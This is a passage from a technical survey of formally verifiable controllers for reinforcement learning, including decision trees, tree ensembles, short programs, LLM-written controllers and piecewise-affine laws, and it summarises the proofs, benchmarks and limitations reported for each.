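2. Approximate g near the target by a linear function, A·s. Find a matrix P such that V(s) = sᵀPs satisfies V(s) ≥ |s|² and sᵀPAs ≤ −|s|². This V is a Lyapunov function for the linear approximation.
3. Replace the plant's equations with a degree-5 Taylor polynomial, so that g is a polynomial too. Find the largest ρ for which V still falls along every trajectory of g in the region where V is below ρ.

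For step 3, note that V changes at the rate 2·sᵀPg(s). The solver looks for a polynomial λ(s), never negative, such that for every s

λ(s)·sᵀPg(s) + (ρ − V(s))·|s|² ≤ 0.

Wherever V is between 0 and ρ, the second term is positive. The first term must then be negative, so V is falling.

For example, let dx/dt = −x + x³ and V = x², so that P = 1 and sᵀPg(s) is −x² + x⁴. With λ = 1 and ρ = 1, the left-hand side is −x² + x⁴ + (1 − x²)·x², which is zero for every x. The inequality therefore holds everywhere, and every trajectory that starts with |x| < 1 settles at zero. No larger ρ would work, because a trajectory that starts at x = 1 stays there.

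Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but much easier if the polynomial is a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it can't be negative. A computer can use convex optimisation to search for such a decomposition and for the coefficients of λ at the same time. Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so the search can miss a valid proof.

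For the cart-pole tree, this took 3.9 seconds and gave ρ = 3.75. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran a method that checks the Lyapunov conditions on one small piece of the state space at a time. After more than ten minutes, it had verified a region 10⁻¹⁵ times as large by volume. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can now check Lyapunov conditions for neural networks, but in 2018 Bastani and colleagues believed that this piece-by-piece method was the only way to prove a network stable.

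The argument has a gap. The calculation assumes the linear formula from the leaf at the target, and Bastani and colleagues take the tree's region of attraction to be the part of the computed region that lies inside this leaf. But a trajectory can start in the leaf and leave it before settling, and another leaf's formula then applies. Lowering ρ until the whole region V ≤ ρ fits inside the leaf would close the gap. Bastani and colleagues suggest biasing the tree so that its splits fall far from the target, which makes this easier.

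The two cart-pole proofs thus concern different trees, and each simplifies the problem in its own way:

| | Safety | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Reinforcement-learned network | iLQR |
| Actions | Left or right, fixed force | Any force up to a limit |
| Plant in the proof | Linear approximation | Degree-5 Taylor polynomial |
| Time covered | Ten steps | Unlimited |
| Starts covered | All variables within 0.05 of zero | All variables within 0.03 of zero |
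| Solver time | 1.5 seconds | 3.9 seconds |

Bastani and colleagues suggest remedies for each approximation. An invariant like the one for toy Pong could remove the ten-step limit, and piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds on the plant could replace the linear approximation. For stability, they suggest either rewriting the equations as an exact polynomial system or including the approximation error in the proof.

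### Why no method works for every tree

Schilling and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every system controlled by a decision tree and running for unlimited time, whether the system meets a reach-avoid specification. This holds even for a very simple plant, in which each step just adds the action to the state.

This is because a tree in a loop can execute a computer program. A machine with two counters can carry out any computation using four kinds of instruction: add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter, jump to another line if a counter is zero, and stop. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine will stop. Schilling and colleagues simulate this machine with three state variables, one for each counter and one for the current line number.

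The upper part of the tree finds the current line by comparing the line number with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Below it, each instruction has a small subtree. For "add one to the first counter", the subtree is a single leaf with the action (+1, 0, +1), where the last +1 advances the program to the next line. A jump first tests whether the counter is at most zero, then uses a leaf that adds the right offset to the line number. The stop instruction sets the line number to zero, which is the goal region. The closed loop reaches its goal exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could verify every tree could also decide whether any given program stops.

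If the number of steps is limited, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof is similar, with one state variable for each cell of a computer's finite tape.

These theorems concern the worst case, so they do not rule out proofs about particular controllers. The toy Pong proof, for example, covers unlimited time. But the theorems show that using a simple controller does not make verification easy in general. The difficulty comes from running the tree repeatedly, and neural networks run in a loop have the same problem.

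### Following sets of states through a tree

The SMT approach describes the system only at discrete steps, so it can miss a violation that happens in between. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor that has to stay inside a corridor. It might be inside at every control step and still leave briefly between two of them. Their method tracks the reachable set in continuous time. For each control period, it does the following:

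1. Send the current set of states down the tree. If the whole set is on one side of a node's threshold, follow only that branch. If the set straddles the threshold, cut it in two and follow both.
2. Each piece now has a fixed action. Compute one set that contains every state the piece can pass through during the period, and another that contains every state it can be in at the end.
3. Check the first set against the unsafe region and start the next period from the second.

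The tool represents sets as Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error interval and follow curved shapes much more closely than boxes do. Cutting a curved set exactly is difficult, so the tool encloses each half in a box, and these cuts cause most of the approximation error. In the worst case, each period also multiplies the number of pieces by the number of leaves, so three leaves and 25 periods would give about 850 billion pieces. In practice, most sets follow one branch most of the time, and a set needs no cut if all the leaves it reaches have the same action.

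On the five-node cart-pole tree, the tool took less than a minute to prove, using the full nonlinear equations, that the pole stays within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of upright. The computation covers half a second of motion, but the result holds for unlimited time because the tool reached a fixpoint. This means that a new set of states lay entirely inside the sets already explored, so continuing couldn't produce any new states. JuliaReach, a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, completed the first four of the 25 control periods in 22 seconds and then stalled at the first cut.

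This is a much stronger result than ten steps of a linear approximation, but the tool found the fixpoint only for the pole's angle and angular velocity. That is enough to show that the pole stays up, since the tree ignores the cart's position and velocity. It doesn't limit how far the cart travels, so the cart could still run off the end of a real track.

König and colleagues count it as a failure if the pole falls or the cart leaves its allowed area. Their verifier works in discrete time and represents the reachable states as a collection of boxes. The tree's leaves are also boxes, so the verifier can cut the sets exactly at leaf boundaries. The approximation error comes from the plant, because one step of its dynamics usually turns a box into another shape. The verifier can also use zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat faces. Linear motion maps a zonotope exactly onto another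 zonotope, but cutting one at a leaf boundary is not exact. Boxes worked better for cart-pole and zonotopes for mountain car, where an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley. To limit the number of sets, the verifier drops any set that lies inside another with the same action.

They tried to prove cart-pole safe for 200 steps. The verifier could guarantee an average of 63.8 steps for the original trees, and at least 92.7 after they retrained the trees on counterexamples. A good return was a poor guide to how much they could prove. None of the trees with a nearly perfect return passed for all 200 steps, and for one of them the guarantee ended after 27. A failed proof doesn't necessarily mean that a tree is unsafe, since the boxes contain states that the system can't reach.

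They had better results on mountain car, proving in 53 of 60 runs that the retrained tree reaches the goal within 200 steps from every start that the standard task allows. To do this, they divided the starts into 16,384 slices and verified each separately. According to König and colleagues, earlier proofs for this task covered only 15–30% of the starts. Schilling and colleagues' own nine-node tree for a version of the task reaches the top within 132 steps from starts between −0.505 and −0.445.

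The largest tree that Schilling and colleagues verified has 177 nodes and controls the quadrotor. They distilled it from a neural network by plain behaviour cloning, with only 500 examples. Their tool verified the tree for the whole starting set at once, in 84 seconds or 6.5 minutes (the paper gives both figures). Earlier researchers had verified the original network by splitting the starting set into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each.

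But trees are not always easier than networks to analyse this way. A network's output usually changes smoothly, so neighbouring states get similar actions and a set of states tends to stay together. In a tree, nearly identical states on either side of a threshold can get opposite actions. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of nodes matters less than how often the reachable set straddles a threshold. In a preliminary attempt, they could not verify a controller for a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down.

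### Ensembles of trees

If a single tree is too crude, several can be combined into an ensemble. Each leaf holds a score for every action, and the policy chooses the action with the highest total across the trees. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) gives an example with three trees and two actions. In one state, the trees give the scores (6, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 5). The totals are (12, 14), so the policy chooses the second action even though the first tree gives the first action a much higher score.

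Ensembles are harder to verify because a leaf of one tree no longer determines the action. The action is only certain to be constant within the overlap of one leaf from each tree. Twenty trees with 16 leaves each have about 10²⁴ combinations of leaves. Most of these overlaps are empty, but a solver still has to find the nonempty ones.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) uses Veritas, a solver made for this problem. Given a box of states and an action, Veritas determines whether the ensemble chooses that action anywhere in the box. It maximises the difference between the action's score and the best competing score, and gradually narrows the box until it overlaps only one leaf of each tree. If the maximum is positive, the ensemble chooses the action in at least one state in the original box.

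This answers a question about a single decision. To prove safety over many steps, they combine it with policy predicate abstraction, a method that three of them had earlier developed for neural policies:

1. Choose some yes-or-no conditions on the state, and group together all states that give the same answers.
2. Draw an arrow from one group to another if the policy can take at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. Veritas decides this for each pair of groups and each action.
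3. Look for a path from a group that contains a starting state to one that contains an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
4. If there is a path, check whether the real system can follow it. If it can't, add conditions that break up the groups responsible and repeat.

Step 2 involves conditions such as y − x = 3, which relate several variables, but Veritas accepts only a separate range for each variable. Jain and colleagues therefore build the condition into the ensemble. For each combination of values that violates it, such as x = 1 and y = 3, they add a small tree that gives the action in question a large penalty. If total scores always lie between −10 and 10, a penalty of 20 is enough, because the action then scores at most −10 and cannot beat any other. But the number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition. Real-valued variables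 have infinitely many combinations, so for these they use the ranges between the ensemble's thresholds instead.

Jain and colleagues distilled neural networks into ensembles for several planning tasks, including stacking blocks and storing aircraft parts for Airbus. Veritas verified the ensembles at least ten times as fast as the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi, except on the smallest block-stacking problems. The ensembles usually chose the same action as their teachers in nearly every state, and were often orders of magnitude faster to verify. In several cases, verifying the ensemble took seconds, while verifying its teacher was still unfinished after 12 hours. The comparison slightly favours the ensembles, because they picked the best of many candidates and discarded any that had failed in simulation.

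Jain and colleagues also tested the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that must not drive into walls. One of its neural teachers was unsafe, but the ensembles distilled from it were provably safe because they turned at the last step, whereas the teacher drove on. The researchers call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the difference. The reverse happened in toy Pong, where the student had a flaw that the teacher lacked.

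More recently, Schubert and Höller used binary decision diagrams, which compactly represent huge sets of states as graphs of yes-or-no questions about individual bits. Their program begins with all starting states and repeatedly computes all possible next states until it finds an unsafe state or no new states appear. Computing the ensemble's choice for every possible state in advance often took far longer than the search itself, so their best version computes it only for the states that the search has just reached.

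On one block-stacking policy, this version took 12 seconds, while the older method, based on Veritas, took 2,118. On a transport policy, it found a violation in 2 seconds, while the older method took 1,075. Schubert and Höller's versions together settled 29 of 30 benchmarks, and the older method settled 26. For the remaining policy, an ensemble of 20 trees that stacks eight blocks, they could show only that no unsafe path has 28 steps or fewer. Their method requires every state variable to be an integer in a limited range, so it does not apply directly to the TurtleBot or to cart-pole.

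## Controllers written as short programs

A decision tree with a fixed action in each leaf needs many leaves to imitate a response that varies smoothly, such as easing the steering back as a car nears the middle of the road. A short program can compute that response in one line of arithmetic. It can also use earlier measurements, whereas a tree tests only the current ones unless its inputs include past ones. But good programs are hard to find, because a small change to a program can alter its behaviour abruptly and there is usually no gradient to show which change would help.

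### A program that drives a racing car

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a simulated car in the racing game TORCS. Their programming language has constants, arithmetic, an operation that looks up a sensor's reading at a chosen past step, and another that combines a series of readings, for example by adding them.

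Even this small language allows far too many programs to search, so an engineer also supplies a sketch, a grammar that limits the shape of the program. In the TORCS sketch, a program is either a PID controller, a standard type that adds proportional, integral and derivative terms, or "if condition then program else program", where each inner program again takes one of these two forms. A condition tests whether a weighted sum of the latest readings is above zero, and conditions can be joined with "and" or "or".

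Here, in simplified notation, is the program that their search found for the accelerator on a track called Aalborg:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:
    3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*SUM(0.44 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
else:
    3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*SUM(0.40 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
```

The first line tests whether the car is almost exactly on the centre line. TrackPos runs from −1 to 1 across the track, so the condition holds in only a thousandth of its width. In that strip, the second line uses the accelerator to bring the engine speed, scaled from 0 to 1, towards a target of 0.44. The proportional term presses the accelerator harder the further the engine speed is below the target. The integral term adds up the shortfall over the last five readings, which corrects a persistent error. The derivative term eases off when the engine speed is rising. Outside the strip,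 the last line does the same with a target of 0.40.

Suppose the car is in the strip and the last five readings are 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are 0.079, 0.002 and −0.488, for a total of −0.41. The program lets up on the accelerator even though the engine is still below its target, because the derivative term outweighs the other two. If the car drifts out of the strip, the output immediately drops by another 0.16.

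The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors, and anyone who knows PID control can follow it. When Verma and colleagues ran the search without conditionals, the best program was six seconds a lap slower on this track, though it is hard to see why such a thin strip should matter.

### Neurally Directed Program Search

Their search method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), uses a trained network as the teacher:

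1. Drive a lap with the teacher, recording the sensor readings and the teacher's actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate those actions closely. Race each one and start from the program with the highest reward.
3. Race a lap with the current program, label the situations it meets with the teacher's actions, as in DAgger, and add them to the data.
4. Build a neighbourhood of similar programs by replacing the numbers with unknowns, deleting some parts and regrowing them from the sketch, shortest first.
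5. Tune the numbers in each neighbour to bring its outputs as close as possible to the teacher's, and keep the closest program.
6. Race that program. If the reward has improved, return to step 3. Otherwise stop and return the previous program.

Step 5 uses Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradient because it picks each new set of numbers to try from the results of earlier trials. The search chooses among neighbours purely by imitation, which can favour a student with a poor return, as the chain example showed. Steps 2 and 6 limit this problem by checking the actual reward.

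Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and allowed each search twelve hours:

| | CG-Speedway-1, lap time | Aalborg, lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| NDPS | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| NDPS without conditionals | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| No teacher | 2:07 | No program finished |
| No fresh states (step 3) | No program finished | No program finished |
| No sketch | No program finished | No program finished |

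The program was 13% slower than its teacher on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. The failure without fresh states clearly illustrates the problem with behaviour cloning. The failure without a sketch means a person had to know in advance that switching between PID controllers was a good way to drive.

On cart-pole, the best version of NDPS had a return of 183, compared with 198 for its teacher and 200 for the three-node tree that Bastani and colleagues distilled. One of the NDPS programs pushes the cart right if the pole's angular velocity is at least the sum of the cart's recent positions, and left otherwise. So a richer language does not guarantee a better student, even on a task where a much simpler language can express a good policy.

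### Keeping the teacher within reach

NDPS imitates a fixed teacher, which may behave in ways that no short program can copy. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed PROPEL, which alternates between two steps:

- **Update.** Hold the current program fixed and train a network, by reinforcement learning, to add a small correction to its output. The combined controller's action is π(s) + λ·f(s), where π is the program, f is the network and λ is a small number.
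- **Project.** Use the combined controller as the teacher and find a program that imitates it, again with DAgger. This program replaces π.

Each teacher is the previous program plus a correction, so it stays close to what the language can express. The second step is called projection, after the geometric operation of finding the point on a surface nearest to a given point.

They also prove that after T rounds, the programs' average cost exceeds that of the best program in the language by at most on the order of σ·√(1/T + ε) + β, where ε is the imitation error in each projection, and σ and β are the noise and bias in the estimated gradients. Imitation errors do not accumulate over rounds, but running more rounds does not remove them. The proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy. This is generally false in control problems because each action changes the states that follow.

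For the experiments, they ran each method with 25 random seeds. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of runs that crashed:

| | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written PID controller | 313, 0% | 244, 0% | 403, 0% |
| Neural network | 79, 24% | 101, 40% | 92% crashed |
| NDPS | 108, 24% | 163, 40% | 92% crashed |
| PROPEL, programs | 94, 4% | 147, 12% | 257, 16% |
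| PROPEL, trees | 78, 4% | 110, 16% | 236, 36% |

NDPS has exactly the same crash rates as the network it imitates, because a network that has not learned to finish a lap gives it nothing useful to imitate. PROPEL's runs started from the slow but safe PID controller in the first row. When Verma, Le and colleagues started from trained networks instead, 92% of the runs on Alpine-2 crashed again. Much of PROPEL's reliability therefore comes from the hand-written controller.

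On the pendulum task, where the controller has to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright, the gap between PROPEL and the network was small. The network scored −133, PROPEL's trees −139 and its programs −188. NDPS scored only −436.

### Changing one expression at a time

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a simpler way to do the projection, without a PID template. The search tries replacing each expression in the current program with every valid expression up to a certain depth. A type system rules out nonsense such as adding a number to a truth value. A replacement can contain the old expression, so the program can grow. The search keeps the version that best imitates the teacher. The rest of the method is the DAgger loop. Small steps take much less computation than one large search. In a test on randomly generated programs, a single search to depth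 five examined about as many candidates as 20 rounds at depth four.

The teacher for the pendulum was a network with two hidden layers of 24 units. After four rounds, the search found this program for the torque, where θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity:

sin θ · cos(exp(sign(ω + exp(cos θ)² − 1)))

The program could swing the pendulum up and balance it. The sign in its formula is practically always 1 or −1, so the outer cosine has only two possible values. The program therefore applies a torque of −0.91·sin θ when ω + exp(cos θ)² is above 1, and 0.93·sin θ when it is below. Although this is a single switch between two simple rules, the switching condition contains an exponential, which lies outside the polynomial arithmetic that Z3 can decide.

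By round 56, the search had found a 121-symbol program that resembled the network more closely but performed only slightly better. Most of the extra length made the program more like the network, with little effect on the return.

### Do programs cope better with new situations?

In 2018, Verma and colleagues reported that their programs could finish laps on four tracks they had not been trained on, while the neural teachers crashed on all four. The programs also tolerated faulty sensors better than the networks did. With a 50% chance of losing readings from the two sensors the program needs, the program trained on CG-Speedway-1 drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres.

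PROPEL's results were less clear-cut. Of the 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track, its programs usually finished in 10 and the networks in 2. Where both finished, the programs were sometimes much slower. When both were trained on Aalborg, the program took 201 seconds to lap G-Track and the network took 91.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that slowness was the explanation. A car that drives slowly is more likely to get round an unfamiliar corner, whatever kind of controller it has. To test this, they halved the weight on forward speed in the reward and trained new networks:

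| Track | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The cautious networks trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three tracks and never failed on a new track. But training was unreliable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish CG-Speedway-1 and only 4 of 15 learned to finish Aalborg, and the table covers only those networks. The experiment still undermines the claim that the original drivers crashed because they were neural networks.

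Their second test used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up markers. Earlier researchers had compared programs that could sense only the cells next to the robot with a network that received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the programs' local view plus the robot's last action. After training on small grids, it solved four of five tasks perfectly on 100-by-100 grids. The programs solved two, and neither approach solved the fifth. Here the original network's difficulty seems to have come from receiving too much information.

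The third benchmark, in which a car has to leave a tight parking space, was the most favourable to programs, though by a small margin. Two of 30 programs and none of 15 networks succeeded from all 100 test starts, which had narrower gaps than in training. Averaged over all starts, the success rate was 16% for programs and 18% for networks.

Rajabpour and colleagues leave open the possibility that programs have an advantage. They recommend benchmarks that require something networks struggle to learn, such as a stack or a queue. One example they propose is SparseMaze, a maze with wide corridors where following a wall isn't enough. A language model wrote a program that solved mazes of every size they tried using breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for shortest paths. A network with memory succeeded about a tenth of the time. However, this comparison repeats the fault they found in the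 Karel experiments, this time in the program's favour. The program reads the full map of walls and the goal's position, while the task as they describe it lets the robot sense only nearby cells.

### Programs that a person can correct

A readable program at least gives a person a chance to notice when a controller relies on the wrong information. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distil networks into decision trees and print them as Python "if" statements. Their method, INTERPRETER, also allows tests on the difference between two measurements, such as the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle. An ordinary tree tests one measurement at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate the same comparison.

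With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, but they failed on two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper. The experiments also cast some doubt on the advantage of Q-DAgger's weights. On Atari Pong, trees of the same size performed about equally well with and without the weights, whereas the trees that Bastani and colleagues grew did better with them. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the slanted tests or a different limit on tree size might explain the difference.

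One of the Pong programs used the opponent's vertical position in place of the ball's, since the two are almost perfectly correlated in normal play. After Kohler and colleagues replaced one variable name, the program also worked against an opponent that stands still after returning the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game whose reward does not encourage rescuing divers, they added a line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver on board. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

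These edits were checked by playing the games. Any earlier proof about the program would have to be run again after such an edit, because changing even one line can affect every later state.

### What anyone has proved

Verma and colleagues proved a smoothness property for the acceleration program above. If the changes between the last six engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006, two successive accelerator commands differ by less than 0.49. A hand calculation roughly confirms this bound. The proportional and derivative terms can change the command by at most (3.97 + 48.79) × 0.006, or about 0.32, and crossing the edge of the centre strip adds 0.16, for a total of 0.48. The integral term adds very little.

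They also proved that the accelerator command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, but acknowledge that this bound is not very useful because the simulator limits commands to a much smaller range. For a PROPEL program, Z3 proved a smoothness property in 0.49 seconds. This property is weaker than the earlier one because it allows commands to differ by up to 0.63 when the engine speed changes by half as much as in the earlier property.

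All of these are open-loop properties, so proving them does not show that the car stays on the track, and the results are much weaker than the closed-loop proofs for decision trees. But even these properties could not be verified for the teacher network used for comparison. It had three layers of 600 units, which was more than Reluplex could handle at the time.

Memory would make closed-loop proofs harder. The cart-pole program that adds up recent positions outputs different actions in the same physical state, depending on how the cart got there. If the sum covers five readings, a proof also has to track the four earlier positions, which raises the number of state variables from four to eight. The parking programs store which of several modes they are in, so a proof has to cover every state in every mode.

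Loops add another difficulty. Every program in the TORCS language finishes, because the summing operation always covers a fixed number of readings. But a program with unrestricted loops might never return an action, and whether it will is again undecidable in general. A person may still be able to prove such a program correct, as in textbook proofs for breadth-first search, but the proof has to match the actual code. For example, the SparseMaze program leaves the starting cell unmarked, a harmless mistake that is easy to miss on a first reading.

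### Programs written by language models

Language models can write controllers in ordinary Python rather than a specially designed language. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) notes that the languages and templates in earlier methods limited what a controller could express. In its approach, a language model writes the controller's structure and a numerical optimiser tunes the parameters, which the model would otherwise have to guess. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, give the model visual feedback on how its controllers behave. On two standard tasks, their programs performed about as well as networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

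*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) goes further by checking such programs with a solver. The programs control a simulated mill that rolls a hot steel slab thinner over as many as 25 passes. For each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the controllers without a neural teacher and revised them using detailed results from the simulator. The best one scored 55.5, against 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller.

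Z3 proved three safety properties for all 174 controllers checked: none rolls the slab thinner than the target, exceeds the mill's limit on thickness removed per pass, or asks for a negative reduction. However, the simulator gives each controller a list of permitted reductions that already excludes any that would violate these properties, and it corrects any choice not on the list. The proof shows that every choice on the list is safe, so it depends far more on the list than on the programs.

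Properties that depend on the code itself were harder to prove. For example, a higher force on the mill should never increase the rolling speed. Z3 proved this for 45 controllers and found counterexamples for 2. The software that translates Python into formulas could not handle the relevant code in the other 127, so Siboni and colleagues tested those on 207 inputs instead.

An early version of the translator also led to false proofs. When it could not translate a variable's new value, it kept the old one, so Z3 "proved" for 63 controllers that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. For the best controller, Z3 had checked a program that never removes anything. The actual program removes 2.0 mm from a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm from a 7.05 mm slab with the same target. The random tests missed this as well. Siboni and colleagues found the fault when they ran the checks on all the controllers,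 and now list this property as unproved for every one.

The same weakness in the best controller can stop production. In one test with a target of 2 mm, the slab reached 5.400015 mm when the largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was slightly too much to remove in one pass, so the rule for finishing the job did not apply. Another rule then selected a 0.5 mm reduction, but the simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness did not change and the controller repeated the same selection until the episode ended. It stalled in 5 of 42 tests outside the range of conditions used in the search, without violating any of the three proven safety properties. Siboni and colleagues suggest requiring the controller to remove at least 1 mm whenever that much remains and the list permits it.

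The proofs also do not cover the forces produced by the controller's choices. In 81 simulated jobs, the best controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written one. A proof that the controller stays within those limits would have to cover the steel and the mill as well as the program.

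## Piecewise-affine and polynomial controllers

Proofs about the whole closed loop are rare for general programs, but restricting a controller to a few kinds of arithmetic makes them much easier. An affine law computes a fixed weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant. A piecewise-affine law divides the state space into regions and uses a different affine law in each. A polynomial law computes a weighted sum that can also include products of measurements.

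The tree that Bastani and colleagues proved stable is a small piecewise-affine control law with one formula per leaf. A ReLU network is also piecewise affine, but its pieces have irregular shapes and there can be too many to examine one by one.

### Why these forms suit proof

A simple example is a plant with one state variable x and control input u, whose next state is 1.1x + u. Without control, x drifts away from zero. Under the affine law u = −0.2x, the next state is 0.9x, so the closed loop is also linear. Many claims about it, such as that every state between −1 and 1 leads to another state in that range, then reduce to linear inequalities. With more variables and more pieces, a solver checks one set of linear inequalities for each piece.

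Polynomial controllers have a similar advantage, because a polynomial controller and a polynomial plant form a polynomial closed loop. A computer can then search for a sum-of-squares certificate, as in the stability proof for the cart-pole tree. The same technique can prove safety. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 in the loop above, and states with |x| > 3 are unsafe. Let E(x) = x² − 4, which is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. Each step changes E by (0.9x)² − x² = −0.19x², which is never positive. E therefore stays negative, so x stays between −2 and 2 and never reaches an unsafe state.

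As with the trees, the plant's equations have to be affine or polynomial too, or an approximation of that form has to replace them.

### One affine law per box

One way to get a piecewise-affine controller is to train a network that can represent only such controllers. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) divides the state space into equal boxes. The network receives the bounds of the box containing the current state and outputs the coefficients of an affine law, which the controller applies to the state itself. All states in a box produce the same coefficients, so after training one can run the network once per box, write down the laws and discard the network.

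An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains this controller directly, without a teacher, so there is no question of how faithfully it copies one. However, this method doesn't help someone who already has a neural controller and wants to know whether it is safe.

In their running example, the plant is dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁³, dx₂/dt = a, and there are four boxes that meet at the origin. Where both variables are positive, the law is

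a = −0.295 − 1.902x₁ − 1.944x₂,

and where both are negative, it is

a = −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂.

The four laws are similar, but the action jumps at the borders between them. At the origin, they give values from −0.17 to −0.30. A set of states that straddles a border has to be split there, as with a decision tree, although the states on either side get similar actions.

Tian and colleagues compared their controllers with ordinary networks, which they checked with two existing tools, *POLAR* (2021) and Verisig 2.0. They started with a single box and added more until the controller reached a preset reward. They also counted how many boxes they needed if each had a constant action instead of an affine law:

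| Task | State variables | Boxes, affine laws | Boxes, constant actions | Time to verify affine laws | POLAR on an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.3 s | 125 s |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 100 | 0.6 s | Not finished |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 16 | 254 | 151 s | Not finished |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1 | 412 | 1,054 s | Not finished |

The times for B1 and B2 are for networks with three layers of 100 tanh units. Across eight tasks and 26 network configurations, verification succeeded every time for the affine laws. For the ordinary networks, POLAR succeeded on 20 and Verisig 2.0 on 9, though Verisig 2.0 does not accept ReLU networks. The largest speed-up was 438-fold, from 1,443 seconds with Verisig 2.0 to 3.3 seconds. Both kinds of controller had about the same rewards and tolerance of sensor noise.

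The quadrotor result is less impressive than it looks, because a controller with one box is just an affine law, here with 13 coefficients for each of three actions. It reached the required reward, which suggests that this task doesn't need a neural network. The paper also lists a tiny starting set for cart-pole, with pole angles from 0.02 to 0.021 radians and a single value for each of the other variables. A harder task with twelve variables might well need more boxes, and splitting every variable's range in two would produce 4,096.

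### Training restricted to safe pieces

Tian and colleagues verify a controller after training it, so the proof can still fail. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, first work out which affine laws are safe in each part of the state space, and then allow the training to use only those:

1. Divide the state space into cells, and divide the range of possible coefficients into boxes.
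2. For each cell and each box of coefficients, compute a set that contains every state the system can reach in one step, from anywhere in the cell and under any law in the box.
3. Mark the obstacles as unsafe. Then mark every cell from which all the boxes of coefficients might lead to an unsafe cell, and repeat until there are no more cells to mark.
4. For each remaining cell, list the boxes of coefficients that lead only to other remaining cells.
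5. Train a small ReLU network for each remaining cell, then adjust its output layer so that all its affine pieces have coefficients in one of the listed boxes.

Suppose there are two boxes of coefficients. If only one of them might take the robot from a cell into an obstacle, the network for that cell must use the other. If both might, the cell is unsafe, and the robot must not enter it from any other cell.

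The adjustment in step 5 is a linear program. The hidden layers determine where the affine pieces meet, and the coefficients within each piece depend linearly on the output weights. The program minimizes an upper bound on the change in the network's output.

If the robot starts in any of the remaining cells, the resulting controller avoids the obstacles at every future time step, even if the training went badly. However, the procedure does not ensure that the robot reaches its goal, since it could avoid the obstacles by circling in open space forever. Sun and Shoukry check goal-reaching separately for each cell's network and retrain only the networks that fail.

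Sun and Shoukry tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with three state variables. The teacher was a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. With 552 cells and 160 boxes of coefficients, the safety analysis took a little over two minutes, collecting the teacher's data took six minutes, and training took about eight. Each cell's network had only four hidden units. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data, with up to three layers of 128 units. For each of these, they found starting states from which the robot hit an obstacle.

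The method was also tested on a small real car, which safely drove several laps of a track. A motion-capture system measured the car's state, and the model included a bounded disturbance to allow for errors.

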